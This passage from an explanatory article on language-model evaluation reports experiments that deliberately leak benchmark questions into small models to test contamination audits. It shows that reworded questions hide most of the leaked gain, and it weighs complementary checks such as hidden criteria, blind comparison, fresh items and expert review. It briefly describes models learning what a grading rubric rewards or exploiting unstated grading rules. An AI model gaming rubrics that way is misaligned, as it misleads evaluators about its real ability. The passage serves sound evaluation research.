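- arithmetic practice with no audit questions
- the same practice plus the exact wording of half the audit questions
- the same practice plus reworded versions of that half

The experiment covered two model families, with ten training runs of each kind. For SmolLM2-360M, training on the exact wording raised the public-form advantage by 2.0 points more than arithmetic practice alone (interval 0.6 to 3.4). For Qwen2.5-0.5B the increase was 4.3 points, but the interval ran from −1.8 to 10.4, so the method clearly detected exact exposure only in SmolLM2. Training on reworded questions produced no detectable advantage in either family.

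They then audited five open models on 200 questions from GSM8K and 200 from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. None met the rule for claiming an advantage from exposure. But the rule requires the intervals for both the raw gap and the gap corrected by the private bank to exclude zero, and the bank had only 60 mathematics and 40 science questions. In simulations with a true ten-point advantage, the rule detected it in only 5% of mathematics audits and 11% of science audits. The audit is therefore weak evidence that the models were clean.

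Ignoring the noise in the private bank would have been worse. SmolLM2-1.7B had a gap of 1.5 points on the science test and −8.8 on the private bank. The second figure came from 40 questions and its interval includes zero, so treating it as exact would have given false confidence in an advantage of about ten points from exposure.

### Why rewording a question is not enough

Opoku and Banahene found a more basic problem when they deliberately contaminated four models by training each on the published wording of 100 mathematics questions. They compared the change in accuracy on those questions with the change on 100 others. The table averages four training runs per model.

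| Model | Gain on the leaked wording | Gain on rewordings it never saw | Difference the audit can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.3 points | 15.4 | 8.9 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 12.5 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 46.0 | 36.1 | 9.9 |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 18.0 | 21.3 | −3.3 |
| Average | 25.2 | 19.2 | 6.0 |

About 76% of the gain (interval 50% to 113%) carried over to the rewordings, where the audit can't detect it. A model that has learned a particular problem and its answer can recognize the problem when it is reworded. For StableLM, the audit would have given a result in the wrong direction.

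The size of this effect in ordinary models is uncertain, because the models tested were small and the leak was large and deliberate. In one run, OLMo also lost 34 points on the questions it had not seen, so part of its gain comes from losing fewer points on the leaked questions.

The first attempt to repeat this on the science test failed. The leaked records ended with the letter of the correct option, but the scoring method compared the probabilities of the options' full text. Training lowered accuracy on the leaked questions by 18 points, so the attempt had not produced any useful contamination. Opoku and Banahene had set a minimum gain in advance and discarded the run because the result fell short.

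The researchers repeated the experiment with the correct option's text in place of its letter. Accuracy rose by 49 points on the leaked questions and 51 points on the rewordings, relative to other questions. The audit's gap between the two was −2 points because its rewordings left the answer options unchanged, so the model could still recognize the right one. When the researchers reworded the options too, the gain was still 24 points.

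Fresh items should therefore pose new problems of the same kind, with different numbers and answers. GSM1k, for example, contains new problems in the style of GSM8K. According to Opoku and Banahene, some model families scored up to 8% lower on it, while others scored about the same. A lower score can also mean that the new problems are harder, so the evaluator should compare the gain from training on both sets, not just the final scores. If training raised the old score by 12 points and the new one by 3, most of the gain probably depended on the old questions.

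### Choosing a complementary test

The suspected artefact determines which second test is worth paying for.

| Suspected problem | Complementary test | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The model learned what the rubric rewards | Hidden criteria that cover what the rubric omits | Expert time to write them and keep them secret |
| The rubric ignores important faults | Blind comparison without the rubric | Several judge calls per prompt, and judges may disagree |
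| The model learned unstated grading rules | Criteria that follow the instruction, or prompts that state the rules | A review of every task and its grading code |
| The model has seen the questions | New problems | Writing and checking many questions |
| The judges share a blind spot | Blind comparison by experts | Slow, expensive and still noisy |

A comparison without the rubric is usually the easiest check to run first, because it needs no new questions or criteria. With three judges and both orders, 500 prompts require 3,000 judge calls. If the judges disagree as sharply as they did on science, more calls to the same models won't resolve the disagreement, and the evaluator needs human experts.

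Hidden criteria take more work at first, but evaluators can reuse them to test many models. They lose their value once developers choose between models by the hidden score, because this favours models that happen to satisfy those criteria. Keeping a second set of hidden criteria for the final decision reduces this problem.

Testing with fresh items takes a lot of work because a small set reveals little. Opoku and Banahene needed 1,500 question versions for their audit, used a language model to write most of them, and read only part of the collection. In their simulations, even an audit with 800 mathematics questions and a private bank of 200 detected a ten-point advantage only 58% of the time. They have designed an audit with 800 questions and a bank of 900 but have not run it.

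Expert judgment comes closest to measuring what the evaluator wants to know, and a small sample may be enough to catch serious harm. Suppose three doctors each compare 100 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote them. At ten minutes per comparison, this takes 50 hours of work. If the majority prefers the trained model's answer in 60 pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%, which barely establishes a preference. It makes sense to give the doctors the pairs on which the rubric and the comparison without it disagree, plus a random sample of the rest to estimate how the model does overall.
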